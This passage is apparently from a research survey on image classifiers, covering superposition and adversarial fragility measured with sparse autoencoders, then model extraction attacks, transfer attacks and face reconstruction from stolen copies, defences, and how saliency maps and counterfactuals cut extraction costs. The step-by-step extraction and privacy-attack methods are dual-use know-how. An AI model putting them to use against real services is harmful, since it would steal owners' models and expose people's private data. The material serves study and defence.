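Stevinson and colleagues note that as the layer widens, accuracy on corrupted images rises but accuracy under attack stays low, and conclude that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The last column of the table is also evidence against superposition as the main explanation. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the layer widened, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. The attack overturned roughly 80% of the correct predictions with the narrowest layer and 85% with the widest. Overlap near the output affects which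 scores an attack disturbs, but removing most of it did not make these networks robust. Features in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change, may still overlap.

The shared geometry can also disappear in more accurate models. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on 14 million images, accuracy was near 100% and the class directions were evenly spaced, in a different order each time. If common confusions between classes give networks the same arrangement, attacks that rely on it should transfer less well between such accurate models. Measuring that transfer would be a useful test of the explanation.

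### Sparse autoencoders as a measure

The class directions near the output are known, but nobody has a list of the features in the other layers. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a longer list z of mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from a dictionary of directions d_i:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

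In the basic autoencoder, training minimises the squared error ‖x − x′‖² plus λ times the sum of the entries of z. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries. If a layer's features are sparse directions, the dictionary may recover them even when they outnumber the layer's units.

Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on the four main stages of ResNet18 networks for ImageNet. One network was trained normally, and the others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders consistently reconstructed the more robust networks' activations with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer features with less overlap should be easier to separate. They could not think of any other change in the networks that would lower the error.

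Another possibility is that the activations of a robust network vary along fewer dimensions. If the activations of a 512-unit layer all lie close to a 20-dimensional subspace, a few dictionary entries can reconstruct them well whether or not the features overlap. In the experiments with weight decay, using fewer dimensions went with more interference between classes. Rescaling each unit's activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, does not rule this out. Shi and colleagues also caution that nobody has tested the confounds of this measure.

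PGD also increased the number of active features. In the last stage, the autoencoder used 126 entries on average for an ordinary image and 351 for one attacked with PGD, but only 128 for one attacked with a single gradient step. In the stage before, PGD raised the number from 73 to 101. One would expect this increase if PGD works by disturbing many overlapping features. But the autoencoder may need more entries simply because the attacked activations are unlike those it was trained on.

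One test suggests that dictionaries do capture the harmful part of an attack. Stevinson and colleagues passed the activations of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, through a sparse autoencoder, one layer at a time. On images where the attack had succeeded, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% at three of the layers tested and to 11% at the last, so the reconstructed activations still contained most of what misled the model.

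Counting features this way is still difficult. Shi and colleagues describe data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary with 1,000 entries did better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best dictionary with two entries. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the network's features.

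### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoders differently. For each dictionary entry, they calculate its share p_i of the total activation over many images. The number of effective features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N},$$

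where N is the number of units in the layer. They speak of superposition when ψ is greater than 1. If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Entries that are rarely active hardly count.

In toy models with 20 features and 5 units, F estimated with an autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the true weights. In a separate test on an artificial logic task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count.

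If superposition is what makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce F everywhere. They tested this on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with training budgets from 0 to 0.3. The results went in both directions:

- With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its value in ordinary networks. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Fashion-MNIST, the harder data set, produced more reduction than MNIST.
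- Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, F fell by up to 50% in the early layers and rose to as much as four times its original value in the late ones. In a version a quarter as wide, the late increase vanished.

Bereska and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy relative to the network's capacity, and adversarial training adds features that help with defence. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and adversarial training removes features. This distinction explains the overall trends but not every result. Sometimes a moderate training budget raised F and a larger one lowered it below its starting value, and networks trained on two classes occasionally had fewer effective features than those trained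 on three.

These results show that adversarial training does not always reduce F, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes fragility. The figures for adversarial training are ratios to the ordinary network, so they don't show whether F exceeds the number of units. For example, a layer with 512 units could go from 100 effective features to 400, a fourfold increase, and still have room for all of them at right angles.

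### Why the ResNet18 results differ

Gorton and Lewis inferred less superposition in robust ResNet18 networks, while Bereska and colleagues found many more effective features in the late layers of theirs. No experiment has yet explained the difference.

The data sets may explain the different results. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same architecture could be in the scarcity regime on ImageNet and in the abundance regime on CIFAR-10. Both results would then fit the theory of Bereska and colleagues, and a much wider network on ImageNet should gain effective features. The late increase disappeared in their narrower ResNet-18 networks, which supports this idea.

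The two measures could also give conflicting results for the same network. The reconstruction error depends on how many features are active on one image, whereas F depends on how many are used over the whole data set. Suppose an ordinary network uses 20 out of 100 features on each image and a robust one uses 8 out of 200, and each network uses all its features equally often. A TopK autoencoder with eight active entries would reconstruct the robust network's activations better, which suggests less superposition. But F would double from 100 to 200. Interference on a typical image might well be lower in the robust network, because fewer features are active at once.

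Differences in procedure are a third possible explanation. With a fixed sparsity penalty, the autoencoder keeps more entries active when a layer's activations are larger, because the squared error grows faster than the penalty. Adversarial training could therefore raise F by enlarging the activations, unless one rescales them first. The training attacks also differed. If Bereska and colleagues measured their attack budgets in the ℓ∞ norm, as is common with PGD, even their smallest budget, 0.1, is about three times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10.

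Applying both measures to the same networks, on both data sets and at several widths, would test this directly. If the data set is the explanation, the measures should agree on each network and change together between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If they disagree on a single network, the measures themselves are at least part of the reason.

### Sufficient, but not necessary

In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, superposition is enough to make a model fragile, and the model was fragile only when features overlapped. They claim no more than this and leave open whether superposition is necessary. Adversarial examples in general don't require it. The classifier that averages 100 weak features has one output and no hidden layer, so it has no superposition, but a modest perturbation of every feature reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Units can also be hard to read without superposition,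 as the rotated features showed.

A network can therefore have several weaknesses at once. An attacker uses whichever one needs the smallest perturbation, so removing superposition might only make the attacker switch to another. This could be why the vision transformers stayed fragile when features in their last layer overlapped less, though overlap in earlier layers would explain this equally well.

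Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. Bereska and colleagues suggest using architectures that discourage superposition and then measuring robustness. Such a test would have to compare networks with similar accuracy and a similar range of learned features, since a network can also reduce superposition by learning fewer features. It should also use strong attacks, because a design that changes the activation function could mask gradients.

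The link to interpretability has even less direct support. These studies measured overlaps, reconstruction errors and effective features, but not how well people understood the networks. Engstrom and colleagues found that the internal features of robust networks are easier to visualise, but they didn't measure superposition. If the late layers of a robust network can hold four times as many effective features as before, they can't be easier to read because they have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such networks may replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with a larger number of interpretable patterns.

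## How a model is copied through its answers, and what the copy is used for

Running PGD on a model or plotting its input gradient requires the model's weights. Companies that offer image recognition over the internet usually keep the weights secret and return only predictions. In model extraction, an outsider gets around this by training a copy on the original model's answers. The outsider knows the copy's weights and can use its gradients to prepare attacks or saliency maps. How far the results apply to the original depends on how closely the two models match and on which inputs they match.

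### The extraction procedure

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the same steps:

1. Choose images to send. They may come from the original's training data, from similar or unrelated photographs, or from an image generator.
2. Record the answers, which may be a label or a score for every class.
3. Train a copy to give the same answers.
4. Measure how good the copy is on test images.
5. Choose new images that the copy is unsure about, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

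The last step is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2020) showed that active learning algorithms make powerful extraction attacks.

There are two common measures of a copy's quality. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define them for an original f, a copy f̂ and N test images as

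$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose the original classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100%, but it gives the same answer as the original on only 90 images, so its fidelity is 90%. A copy that repeats every answer, including the ten errors, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that a thief who wants a free classifier needs accuracy, while someone who wants to learn how to attack the original needs fidelity. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on the cleverhans blog about the same work, adds that attackers should choose a method that suits their purpose.

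### Recovering a linear model exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, no training is necessary. If the model returns the probability p of one class, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

Each answer is a linear equation in the d weights and the bias b, so d + 1 suitable queries determine them all. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so 3,073 queries are enough. The simplest choice is to send a black image, which gives b, and then 3,072 images, each with a different value set to 1 and the rest set to 0. Each of these gives b plus one weight.

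In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied linear models trained on several small data sets this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy matched its original on all the inputs tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

If the model returns only labels, the attacker learns only which side of the decision boundary each image is on. To find a point on the boundary, the attacker can take two images with different labels and repeatedly halve the line between them, each time querying the midpoint and keeping the half that crosses the boundary. Ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Determining the whole boundary takes 3,072 such points in general position, and therefore about 31,000 queries, ten times as many as with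 scores. The attacker still learns the weights only up to a common factor, because doubling w and b changes no label. Tramèr and colleagues found that label-only attacks on linear models with several classes and on small neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks with scores.

### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes wherever one of its units switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues used these kinks to recover the weights of networks with one hidden layer. They queried the network at inputs along a straight line until they found a kink, then measured how much the slope changed there in each input direction. Suppose a network has two inputs and contains the term 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5). When the unit switches on, the slope changes by 6 in the first direction and by 8 in the second, so the unit's input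 weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. They then used further queries to determine the signs, and linear algebra to solve for the output layer.

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can recover only the ratios between the weights going into a unit, because doubling those weights and halving the ones going out leaves every answer unchanged. The order of the units is also arbitrary, so the most the attacker can recover is a network that computes the same function.

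On MNIST, copies of networks with up to 50,000 weights took between 150,000 and 600,000 queries to make and agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. With an extra training step to correct small errors, the method reached 99.3% fidelity on networks with 400,000 weights, using about 4.8 million queries. Every adversarial example that Jagielski and colleagues made against the copies with PGD also fooled the originals.

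The attack needs the scores before the softmax, as 64-bit numbers, and it doesn't extend to deep networks. In a deep network, the kinks of all layers are mixed together, the attacker can't directly set the input of a unit in a later layer, and small errors in the first layer grow in the next. Learning a network from examples also gets harder with depth. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) cites a theoretical result that the learnability of networks with random weights falls exponentially with their depth. The result covers algorithms that use the data only through noisy averages, as gradient descent does. Trained networks are evidently easier to learn, since people do copy them, though only approximately.

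### Copying deep image classifiers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them and trained a first copy. They then made a new image from each old one by changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the sign of the copy's gradient, because the labels of such images should be the most informative. Each round doubled the set, which contained 6,400 images after six rounds. The copy classified only 67.0% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. Querying the classifier with random noise instead did not work.

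Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, dropped the requirement that the images be related to the task. An attacker could send random photographs to a bird-species classifier, for example, and train a copy with a different architecture on the scores the classifier returned. They made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30.

Scores are much more useful than labels alone when the images are unrelated to the task. If a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a photograph of a teapot "ship", the label is almost meaningless, but the ten scores indicate how strongly the teapot's shapes and textures count towards each class. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the *Knockoff Nets* attack on classifiers including a CIFAR-10 model with 94.6% accuracy. After 100,000 queries, the copy of this model reached 88.2% accuracy when trained on scores but only 53.6%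 when trained on labels.

Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also training the copy on images they had not sent to the original model. Their attacker had the CIFAR-10 training images but not the labels. With 250 queries, ordinary training gave the copy a fidelity of 53.6%. Also training the copy on its own guesses for the other images raised fidelity to 88.8%, and to 94.0% with 4,000 queries.

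They also copied a much larger model, which its owners had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A network trained on the model's answers for the 1.3 million ImageNet training images had a fidelity of 96.2%, measured on the top five classes. But the same network trained on the ordinary ImageNet labels, without querying the model, had a fidelity of 95.1%. Two good classifiers for the same task agree on most images because both classify them correctly. A fidelity figure is therefore informative only when compared with that of a model trained without the original's answers.

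### Which factors matter most

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) compared 180 ways of copying a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns only labels, and applied each to three original models. The table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 copy of one original, a ResNet-34 with 93.6% accuracy. CINIC-10 is a harder data set with the same ten classes, and Stable Diffusion generated the artificial images.

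| Images sent | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Artificial images | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

The choice of images mattered more than knowing the original's architecture. A ResNet-18 sometimes copied a ResNet-34 better than another ResNet-34 did, especially with few queries. Pre-training also mattered. A small network trained from scratch on the artificial images reached 68.3% fidelity when the original had also been trained from scratch, but 51.0% when the original had been pre-trained on ImageNet.

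More accurate originals were easier to copy. When copy and original had the same architecture, the copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the original's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. One likely reason is that the original makes few mistakes on its own training images, so its answers to them contain little information about its errors on other images. In one case the copy was much more accurate than the original but a poor replica of it. A pre-trained ResNet-34 that learned from a smaller network with 91.8% accuracy reached 96.3%, although its fidelity was only 92.0%.

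Choosing the artificial images by active learning raised the copy's accuracy to 78.5% with 10,000 queries. The method in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) needed about two million queries to reach 75% on CIFAR-10. But the first attacker starts with more data, even without any CIFAR-10 images, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of real photographs and the ResNet-18 copy began with ImageNet weights.

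Such differences make most published results hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* counts 47 papers on copying the behaviour of image classifiers and finds that only a small fraction are comparable. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also treats a fidelity figure as meaningful only alongside the number of queries used to reach it.

Researchers have also copied object detectors and image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, add vision-language models and diffusion models to the list. An encoder returns hundreds of numbers per query, so each answer contains more information than a label. But because it doesn't return labels, fidelity can't be measured by how often the copy and the original agree on one, and needs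 another definition, such as the distance between their feature lists. Research on these models is still too scattered to show which factors matter most for them.

### Attacks prepared on a copy

Papernot and colleagues built their copy to attack the original, MetaMind's model. They altered the MNIST test images using a one-step attack on the copy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which leaves the digits readable to people. MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of the altered images. With a second copy, which started from 150 MNIST images instead of the hand-drawn digits, it misclassified 84.2%.

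A copy that was right only two thirds of the time was good enough for an attack. They report that the gradients of their copies correlated with those of the original, and an attack needs only a rough correlation. In the earlier example of an ImageNet photograph whose gradient entries all have the same size, an attacker with the true gradient raises the loss by about 2.4. If a copy's gradient has the right sign for only 60% of the entries, the 40% with the wrong sign cancel the effect of another 40%, which leaves a fifth of the increase, or about 0.47. This is still about 80 times the effect of random noise, and a budget five times as large would make up the difference. Used as an explanation, the same gradient would give the wrong direction of influence for 40% of the pixel values.

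The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate copies make better attacks. Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with a copy of a traffic-sign classifier that was 60.1% accurate transferred at least about as well as those made with two copies that were 71.4% accurate. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a positive correlation between accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10. When the number of queries increased from 10,000 to 200,000, the copy's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.8% and the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first compares copies with different architectures and the second follows one method as it gets more data. In both cases, the attacker could not have predicted the chances of success well from the copy's accuracy.

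Whether adversarial examples transfer from the copy to the original also depends on the attack used to make them. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, between 0% and 16% transferred, even though many of the copies had high fidelity. The paper used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the copy's decision boundary. The resulting example lies just past that boundary, so a slight difference between the two models' boundaries can make it fail on the original.

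A copy can also help an attacker recover private data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognises the faces of 40 people, using 41,216 queries, and then used the copy to find the image that maximised each person's score. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those obtained from the original's weights. Running the same search by querying the original would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

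### Explanations computed on a copy

Like the attacker, an outside auditor, such as a regulator or a researcher, can only send images and read answers. The auditor may want to know whether a classifier relies on the background of a picture. With a copy, the auditor can plot saliency maps and examine internal features. Whether the findings also hold for the original depends on the kind of agreement between the two models.

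If a copy gives the same scores as the original model on every possible input, the two have the same gradients and therefore the same gradient maps, and an attack that fools one fools the other. Jagielski and colleagues note that such a copy would also let someone check whether the original's internal representation contains attributes unrelated to the task. This is less certain, because two networks can compute the same function with different internal units.

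If a copy gives the same label as the original on every possible input, it is good enough for attacks, but its saliency maps can still differ from the original's. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a positive score means "dog". The original's score is x₁ and the copy's is x₁(1 + x₂²). Because 1 + x₂² is always positive, the models give the same label to every input and have exactly the same adversarial examples. At the point (1, 1), however, the original's gradient is (1, 0) and the copy's is (2, 2), so the copy's map shows two equally important pixels when the original uses only one. The gradients are sure to point the same way only on the decision boundary.

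In practice, people measure fidelity on ordinary images, which is even weaker evidence that the copy's gradients match the original's. In the earlier example of images with two equal pixels, the model that outputs the first pixel and the one that outputs the average give the same score on every real image but have different gradients. A gradient depends on how the score changes when each pixel changes separately, and the real images contain no examples of this.

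Jagielski and colleagues found that copies of a model can agree with it much less often on unusual inputs than on ordinary images. They copied a Fashion-MNIST classifier using different random seeds, and the copies' fidelity was 93.4% on test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples made against the original, and 60.2% on random noise. Using the same seeds as the original raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because graphics processors do not always perform arithmetic in the same order. The researchers did not compare gradients, but models that disagree this often on slightly altered images are unlikely to have the same gradients.

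An attacker can live with this uncertainty because one query is enough to find out whether an adversarial example works. An auditor can use queries in a similar way. If the copy's gradient at an image x is g, the auditor can choose a direction u, for example one that brightens the background, and compare

$$\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}\quad\text{with}\quad g\cdot u$$

for a small step h. This takes two queries, provided the original returns scores with enough digits. Measuring the original's whole gradient in this one-value-at-a-time manner takes at least 150,529 queries for a single ImageNet photograph. For the 1.3 million queries that went into the largest copy above, an auditor could measure the gradients of about eight photographs directly. A copy is therefore most useful for finding suspicious patterns across many images, which the auditor can then check on the original.

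Another useful check is to train several copies with different seeds. If their maps disagree, at least some of the maps reflect the randomness of training and not the original model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies that share images and pre-training may also share errors.

The original may be fragile even if no attack on the copy succeeds, and it may have a backdoor even if the copy shows no sign of one. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks take an enormous number of queries to copy exactly, because their behavior changes on only a tiny fraction of inputs. For images with 256 brightness levels, copying a network with one hidden layer of 30 units can take on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. A backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to find for the same reason. Ordinary queries almost never contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn how the original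 responds to it.

### Defences and their limits

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) divides defences into those that detect copying and those that try to prevent it. It concludes that many of them can be fooled or work only under specific conditions.

The simplest defence against copying is to reveal less in each answer. Rounding the scores or returning only labels defeats the exact attack on networks with one hidden layer, which depends on very precise answers. These measures make training a copy harder but don't prevent it. When Jagielski and colleagues limited the large ImageNet model's answers to its top five scores, the copies were nearly as good as those trained on all 1,000. Some services reveal more by returning a saliency map with each prediction, which gives an attacker more to learn from.

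The owner can also falsify some answers, but this harms paying customers too. *Attackers Can Do Better* tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than one percentage point.

Detection systems that look for unusual queries may flag synthetic images close to the decision boundary, but an attacker who sends ordinary photographs of the right kind looks like any other customer. Limiting the number of queries per customer doesn't help much if the attacker has many accounts. The largest attack in the table used 45,000 queries, which would be 100 per account if spread over 450 accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses this situation.

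These defences also affect auditors. If a service returns only labels, an auditor cannot compare slopes with two queries, and falsified answers can mislead an auditor about what the model does. An owner who wants both secrecy and outside scrutiny could give approved auditors exact scores, or the weights, under a separate agreement.

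## How explanations make copying cheaper

The more precisely an explanation describes what a model computes, the more it helps someone who wants to copy the model. An edge detector's outline of an object doesn't help, because anyone can produce it without the model. An exact input gradient depends on the model's weights, and for the simplest models it reveals all of them. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) describes a tension between explaining a model's decisions and keeping the model secret.

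### What a single gradient reveals

The gradient of a linear score w·x + b is w for every image, so one saliency map reveals all the weights, and the score returned with it gives b. Recovering the same classifier from scores alone takes 3,073 queries for 32 by 32 colour images. If the service instead returns the gradient of the probability p, which is p(1 − p)w, the attacker can divide by p(1 − p) to get w. For example, if p is 0.8 and the map shows 0.032 for a pixel, the pixel's weight is 0.032/0.16 = 0.2.

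An attacker could measure everything in the map from precise scores by changing one pixel value at a time, but the map provides all 3,072 measurements in one answer.

Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and d input values:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

The gradient of this network is the sum of the vectors w_i A_i for all units that are switched on. It stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The attacker recovers the network as follows:

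1. Choose a random line through the input space and search it, by repeated halving, for two nearby points with different gradients.
2. Subtract one gradient from the other. If a single unit switched between the two points, the difference is w_i A_i, up to its sign.
3. Repeat this until there is one vector for each hidden unit.
4. Query 2h more points and solve linear equations for the signs.

Jagielski and colleagues used the same kinks, but without gradients they had to measure the change in slope separately for each input direction.

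The method takes on the order of h log h gradient queries. With predictions alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has dh + h weights and each answer is a single number. For 784 input values and 100 hidden units, h log h is about 460 and dh is 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the network has no bias terms and that the vectors A_i are linearly independent, which means there can't be more hidden units than input values. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

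### Training a copy to match gradients

For their experiments, which included deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies in the usual way but added a term for the gradient:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big).$$

The first term penalises differences between the gradients of the original f and the copy f̂, and the second penalises differences between their predictions. On MNIST, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. The saving was smaller for more complex models:

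| Original model | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | about 1,000 times |
| MNIST, two layers or convolutional | about 100 times |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | at least 100 times |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 or ResNet-18 | about 10 times |

Gradients also made random noise useful as queries. With noise images, the copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but 71% after 10,000 queries that returned only predictions. The gradient at a noise image still depends on the network's weights, even though the prediction contains little information about digits.

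Gradients seemed to help more when the copy had a more complex architecture than the original. On MNIST, they reduced the number of queries by a factor of 100 when a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, but at first only by a factor of ten when a one-layer network copied a two-layer one. On CIFAR-10, they reduced queries by a factor of ten when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11. Milli and colleagues also replaced the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, which cleans up the map for human viewers, and chose the settings that gave the best-looking maps. This made practically no difference, so it did not protect the model from being copied.

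Milli and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy but not the quality of their saliency maps. Matching gradients should also make those maps more reliable, because the gradient term penalises differences that can't be detected from labels alone.

### Generating queries from returned gradients

An attacker without suitable images can train a generator to make them. The generator looks for images x on which the copy and the original disagree, and the copy then learns from the original's answers. If D measures the disagreement, the generator needs the gradient

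$$\nabla_x D=\sum_c \frac{\partial D}{\partial f_c}\,\nabla f_c(x)+\sum_c \frac{\partial D}{\partial \hat f_c}\,\nabla\hat f_c(x),$$

where c ranges over the classes. If the service returns scores, the attacker can calculate everything here except ∇f_c(x), the original's own gradients. Earlier attacks estimated these by making small changes to each image and querying the original again. *MEGEX* (2021) takes them from the saliency maps that the service returns.

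*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports results for MEGEX, an attack that uses explanations to copy a model. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while the baseline without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

The size of this advantage depends on the baseline, which the MEGEX researchers reproduced themselves. The original paper on the baseline method reported 88.1%, and against that figure the gain at 20 million queries would be 3.5 points instead of 10.5. Both budgets are also far larger than the 1,000 queries Oliynyk and colleagues used to make a fairly good copy, although they had suitable photographs and a pre-trained network.

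Oksuz and colleagues report that two kinds of processed gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, helped MEGEX on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues found a different result for SmoothGrad, possibly because their copies also learned from the predictions on real images, while MEGEX uses the map as an exact derivative to steer the generator.

### Counterfactual explanations

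A counterfactual explanation gives the attacker a point just across the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest path from an input to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector w. One exact counterfactual therefore gives the direction of w and a point on the boundary, which together determine the whole boundary. Finding the boundary from labels alone takes about 31,000 queries for 32 by 32 colour images.

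Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on the original inputs and their counterfactuals. On census records, their copies reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. In a later attack, the attacker also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives points on both sides of the boundary. The extraction experiments with counterfactuals listed by Oksuz and colleagues all used tabular data, so it is uncertain how much counterfactuals would help with photographs.

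### How much the explanation itself adds

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons, such as better queries or more training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}}=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

Here M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attack. The attacker sees the prediction o and the explanation e, has background knowledge K, and can make Q queries. Only the explanation differs between the two terms.

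Anli Yan and colleagues made such a comparison in 2022. They trained copies to reproduce either the original's predictions alone or its predictions and saliency maps together. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the maps raised accuracy by up to these amounts:

| Data set | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 points |

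The gains may be small on the first two data sets because predictions alone already produce good copies there.

Explanations don't help every attack. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, uses LIME or SHAP to choose which input features to change for the next query. It worked on several tabular data sets but was useless on images when the explanations scored single pixels, because changing one pixel hardly affects an image classifier's prediction. Pixel scores might still help an attacker who uses them differently, for example as training targets.

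*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which information helps the AUTOLYCUS attack on tabular data, using six data sets with five kinds of model each. Choosing features by their SHAP or LIME ranking was on average no better than choosing them at random. LIME also returns the range that a numeric feature falls into, such as "age between 28 and 48". Using the edges of these ranges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points.

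But LIME's default ranges are quartiles of the background data and don't depend on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without the service. The table gives the fidelity of the copies for logistic regression on a crop data set, and the average over all 30 combinations.

| Attack | Crop data | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOLYCUS with LIME's range edges | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| AUTOLYCUS without the edges | 39.5% | 69.6% |
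| Random features and the attacker's own edges | 82.3% | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE, which also searches for the decision boundary | 91.6% | 80.1% |

These results show a weakness in the formula for marginal leakage. LIME's edges add 41 points on the crop data if the attack stays fixed, but nothing if the attacker can switch to the best attack that doesn't use explanations. A service that wants to know how much releasing an explanation helps attackers should make the second comparison, since real attackers can adapt.

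The experiments assume that the attacker has data of the same kind, sees probabilities and trains a copy of the same model type. When the attacker had data for just over a third of the classes, the service's edges were 5.4 points better than the attacker's own. The conclusion also doesn't apply to input gradients, which depend on the model as well as the data.

### How explanations reach an attacker

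The examples so far mostly involve a service that returns explanations to anyone who sends a query. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish this from four other routes, which need different safeguards:

| Route | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns the explanation | A saliency map for each uploaded photograph | Less detailed explanations, limits on queries |
| The attacker derives it from predictions | A map calculated on a copy | Less detailed predictions |
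| Another person's explanation leaks | A stolen medical report with a saliency map | Access control, early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | Gradients calculated for debugging | Restricted access to models and training records |
| The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model | A simple model that imitates the original | Privacy tests before release |

Because of the second route, turning off explanations may not stop an attack that uses them. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) describes an explanation-guided attack that was as accurate against models that release no explanations as against models that do.

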